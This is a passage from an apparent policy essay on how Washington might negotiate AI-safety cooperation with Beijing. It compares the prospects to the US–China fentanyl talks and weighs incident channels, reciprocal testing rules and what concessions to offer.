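The objection is that bargaining produced many of the results. China returned to drug talks when Washington delisted the forensic institute, and it introduced export permits as part of a tariff deal. Zha notes that China rejected the link between fentanyl and tariffs when Trump first made it, but accepted a bargain based on it within nine months. Washington also cannot separate the subjects on its own, because Beijing can cut off any channel. A sensible compromise would protect the incident channel, which requires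 little of either government and would be most useful in a crisis, and leave more demanding measures open to bargaining.

Washington will probably also have to offer Beijing something in return for measures that burden it, such as pre-release tests or limits on the most dangerous open models. Some proposals start with easier steps. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposes easy exchanges that build up to real technical and political cooperation. These steps may not lead to harder ones, since after Woodside China did the easy things on fentanyl and then mostly stopped there.

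It is hard to decide what to offer China in return for cooperation on AI risk. Xi's delegation wanted looser chip controls in September, but better chips would speed up the AI development that worries Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that Beijing sees AI dialogues as a way to get more access to technology. Even joint safety work could have this effect, since methods that make AI safer can also make it easier to use. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore considers non-technical subjects less risky, such as agreeing on thresholds for dangerous capabilities or comparing how the two countries run their safety institutes. Salib would threaten to restrict trade instead of offering a reward, but China answered the fentanyl tariff with tariffs on American farm goods.

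Reciprocal limits look more promising. Washington had nothing equivalent to offer on fentanyl, because hardly any of the chemicals came from the United States. On AI, it could offer to hold American laboratories to the same tests and reporting rules it wants for Chinese ones, which would give Beijing protection that chips do not. Trump's dislike of regulation is a serious obstacle, and Beijing would struggle to check that American companies complied.

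American officials could also appeal to China's own exposure, citing Chinese documents such as Framework 2.0 and the commerce ministry's explanation of its draft controls. They had much less to cite on fentanyl.

This approach has problems too. A warning from Washington about open models may sound like an attempt to weaken a strong Chinese industry, particularly after three US agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of copying American models' outputs. Chinese scientists would probably be more persuasive. A more frightened Beijing might also protect only itself, by strengthening its own networks and punishing hackers who attack Chinese targets, while still letting companies publish the same models for the rest of the world to use. China's drug controls towards Myanmar and Laos suggest that exposure to a threat improves the rules more than their enforcement.
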